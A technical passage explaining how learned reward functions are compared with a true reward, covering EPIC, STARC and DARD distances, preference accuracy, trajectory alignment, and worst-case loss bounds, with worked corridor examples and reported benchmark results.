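These add up to zero. The table shows the calculation for a step from cell 2 to cell 1 in the five-cell corridor, with γ = 1 and all five cells equally likely. EPIC also needs rewards for impossible jumps between cells, so the original reward is −1 for every jump that doesn't start at the goal.

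| | Original reward | Φ = −distance | Φ = +distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Plus average reward for leaving cell 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Minus average reward for leaving cell 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Minus average reward overall | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Standard form | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All three rewards have the same standard form, which is 0.8 for any transition that ends at the goal and −0.2 for any other.

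The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards, over transitions from a "coverage distribution" such as the runs of a random policy. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. The distance between any two of the three corridor rewards is therefore 0, although they predict that a person prefers segment A to segment B with probabilities of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.02.

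Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimized for the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

in return under the true reward R. The norm ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards, and K limits how much more often an optimal policy makes some transition than the coverage distribution does. This bound holds even if the environment's dynamics change, but it can be very loose. If all rewards have about the same size, two policies' returns can't differ by more than 2‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) anyway, so the bound rules nothing out unless the distance is below 1/(8K). With uniform coverage of five cells and two actions, K can be as large as 50, which makes that threshold 0.0025.

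### What held-out preferences measure

Another common test is held-out preference accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training for which the learned reward gives the chosen segment the larger partial return. Suppose the true corridor reward is the one shaped with −distance, and a learner outputs the one shaped with +distance. People choose A 98% of the time, while the learned reward gives B the larger partial return, so its accuracy on this pair is 2%. But its EPIC distance from the true reward is zero, and an agent that optimizes it perfectly still goes right, which is optimal under the true reward.

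Conversely, adding 2 to the reward for every step before the episode ends turns −1 into +1, so the agent avoids the goal. But the shifted reward predicts held-out choices between equal-length clips that stop by the end of the episode exactly as well as the true reward does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 1, the maximum, because every reward has changed sign.

EPIC detects the shift only because steps after the goal still have zero reward. If the learned function also gives each of those steps a reward of 2, the reward changes by the same amount on every transition and the EPIC distance is zero. An agent whose training episodes stop at the goal would still avoid reaching it.

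### Removing successor redistribution

EPIC can treat two rewards as different even if they differ only by successor redistribution, which doesn't matter to an agent in a fixed environment. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) that ignore redistribution as well as shaping. One way to standardize a reward for this purpose is

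c(R)(s, a, s′) = expected value of [R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)],

where S′ is now the random next state of action a in state s, and π is any fixed policy. This is the advantage of the action under π. Shaping doesn't change advantages, and averaging over next states removes any redistribution. The next step divides the result by its norm to remove the scale, and the last measures how far apart the two normalized rewards are.

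STARC requires γ < 1. If we set γ = 0.9 in the corridor and let π be "always go right", all three rewards have the same standard form, the optimal advantages. The STARC distances between them are therefore zero, even though their probabilities of preferring A are 50%, 97% and 3%. A reward fitted to regret-based preferences would also be at distance zero from them, since it consists of the optimal advantages.

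Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Suppose we switch from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the learned reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. The return lost under the true reward R₁ is at most

U × (best return − worst return under R₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant L times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, which is stricter than having the same optimal policies.

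EPIC has no such lower bound. Its upper bound also depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even if all policies have nearly the same return. But STARC's guarantees hold only for the environment used to compute the distance. In the slippery corridor, a reward of 21 for success and −89 for slipping had the same expected value as the true reward until the floor became less slippery. The STARC distance between these two rewards is zero in the old corridor, but EPIC could have detected the difference.

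The table compares the tests on several changes to the corridor's original reward. The STARC distances are computed with Euclidean norms, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Change | Choice probabilities for equal-length clips | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Can change | 0 | 0 |
| Successor redistribution on a slippery floor | Can change | Can be above 0 | 0 |
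| New rewards for impossible transitions | Same | Can be above 0 | 0 |
| Adding 2 to every step before the episode ends | Same | 1 | 2 |
| Doubling the penalty for steps left | Can change | Above 0 | Above 0 |

The last change keeps "go right" optimal, so both distances can also count harmless differences as errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders evaluation measures from weak, which require only the right optimal action, to strong, which require the full reward. EPIC and STARC fall between these extremes.

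### Distances and returns for learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, where a simulated point mass must move around a wall to reach a goal. A program that knew the true reward labeled preferences between pairs of five-step clips. The reward learned from these preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.069 from the true reward. Agents trained on it had a return of −5.57, almost as good as the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. A reward learned from demonstrations had a distance of 0.572 and led to a return of −27.3. The distances also predicted which rewards would still work after the researchers moved the wall.

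The measured distance depends on which transitions the test covers. A reward called Mirage was built to match the true reward except near a false goal, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's runs and 0.397 on runs that mixed expert and random actions. Agents trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4.

A different problem is that EPIC's averages include the rewards of impossible transitions, which even unlimited comparisons can't determine. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) therefore propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. DARD draws next states from a model of the environment, so it mostly uses transitions that could happen.

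The researchers tested both distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. A program again provided the preferences. For comparison, they trained a reward on numerical labels for each transition. The table gives distances from the true reward, measured on random behavior.

| Environment | Reward learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return under the true reward |
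|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Numerical labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Numerical labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave both rewards large distances, although agents trained on either did better than agents trained on the true reward, which had a return of 9.6. In Reacher, EPIC rated the preference-based reward as better, but agents trained on it got a much lower return. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly in both environments. DARD works less well where neighboring transitions have almost the same reward, because errors in the learned reward can then be larger than the real differences.

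Skalse, Farnik and colleagues tested the distances on rewards that did not come from preferences. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norms. STARC was harder to estimate from samples. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 instead of zero. A reward with a second, false target was still farther away, at 1.26.

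### Recent tests

A learned reward can be closer to the true reward than another and still lead to a lower return. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from several kinds of simulated feedback and measured both EPIC distance and return in three grid worlds. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one 100. In a grid with a cliff, one demonstration led to a higher return than 64 preferences did (80 against 59), but the reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true one (0.61 against 0.65). Preferences gave the smaller distance in all three grids, but the demonstration gave the higher return in two of them. Combining four kinds of feedback raised the return in the cliff grid to 100, although the distance was still 0.48.

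*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined four methods that repeatedly revise a reward function to improve the resulting policy. It found almost no relation between EPIC distance and benchmark score, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four other simulated control tasks. But all the transitions came from a competent policy, and such narrow coverage also made Mirage look nearly perfect.

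Coverage of transitions is often poor in practice. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves only between neighboring cells can make fewer than 400 of them. They add more averages to EPIC's formula to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. They also object that STARC needs value functions, which can take about as much computation as a policy.

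Comparing full runs avoids some of these difficulties. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of runs, or of distributions over runs, agrees with a reference ranking. Shaping doesn't affect the ranking of two distributions if runs never end and both distributions have the same mix of starting states. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used this coefficient to compare learned rewards with the true one because training policies took too much computation.

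### The worst loss over all rewards that fit

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the distances are useful for benchmarks where researchers know the true reward. When nobody knows it, we can still ask how much we might lose by acting on incomplete information. Lazzati and Metelli consider the worst loss that any reward fitting the data could cause, instead of asking whether all such rewards are equivalent.

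Let F be the set of rewards that fit the data, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For example, x could be a policy and L(r, x) the return it loses compared with the best policy under r. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the x that achieves

I = min over x of [max over r in F of L(r, x)].

They call I the uninformativeness of the data for this purpose. Most methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from F and treat it as the true one, which provides no such guarantee.

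In their treatment of Bradley–Terry feedback, a person prefers trajectory ω₁ to ω₂ with a known probability q, and F contains every reward for which

G(ω₁) − G(ω₂) = log[q / (1 − q)].

With several comparisons, F contains the rewards that satisfy all the conditions.

The error depends on what we use the reward for. Suppose F contains the three corridor rewards. For choosing a policy, I is zero, because going right is optimal under all three. For estimating the partial return of A minus that of B, the possible values are 0, 4 and −4, so the best estimate is 0, with a worst-case error of 4. If F contained shaped rewards with arbitrarily large potentials, this error would have no limit. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming all rewards are between 0 and 1.

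An unknown constant shift can cause large losses even in choosing a policy. Suppose equal-length comparisons can't determine whether the reward per step in the five-cell corridor is −1 or +1, with γ = 0.9 and a start in cell 3. Going straight to the goal loses nothing if the reward is −1 but 7.29 if it is +1, while wandering forever loses 7.29 in the first case and nothing in the second. A policy that reaches the goal after a random delay can limit the loss to about 3.6 in both cases, which is the value of I.

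Near-ties do much less harm. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, one candidate reward pays 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and another pays 1 − Δ for a₁ and 1 for a₂. The optimal actions differ, so the framework of Skalse and colleagues would classify the data as inadequate. But always choosing a₁ loses at most Δ. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest that choosing each action half the time would be even better, but this loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. The best mixture chooses a₁ with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and loses at most Δ/(1 + Δ).)

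The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It searches F for the rewards that give the largest difference in expected return, M, and the smallest, m. The midpoint, (M + m)/2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is (M − m)/2. The main version accepts demonstrations and error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies, but not Bradley–Terry probabilities.

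In a small experiment, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of items on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL was used to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left for five steps, where the true difference was 0.39. It received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with Alice's reward. This feedback allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward from F could have doubled that error to 1.64.

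Since the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback didn't even determine which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm had the exact policies and dynamics, so the uncertainty came entirely from partial identifiability. With human data, the set F might not contain the true reward, for example if people judge segments by regret while the learner assumes they use partial return. The actual loss could then exceed the computed worst case.
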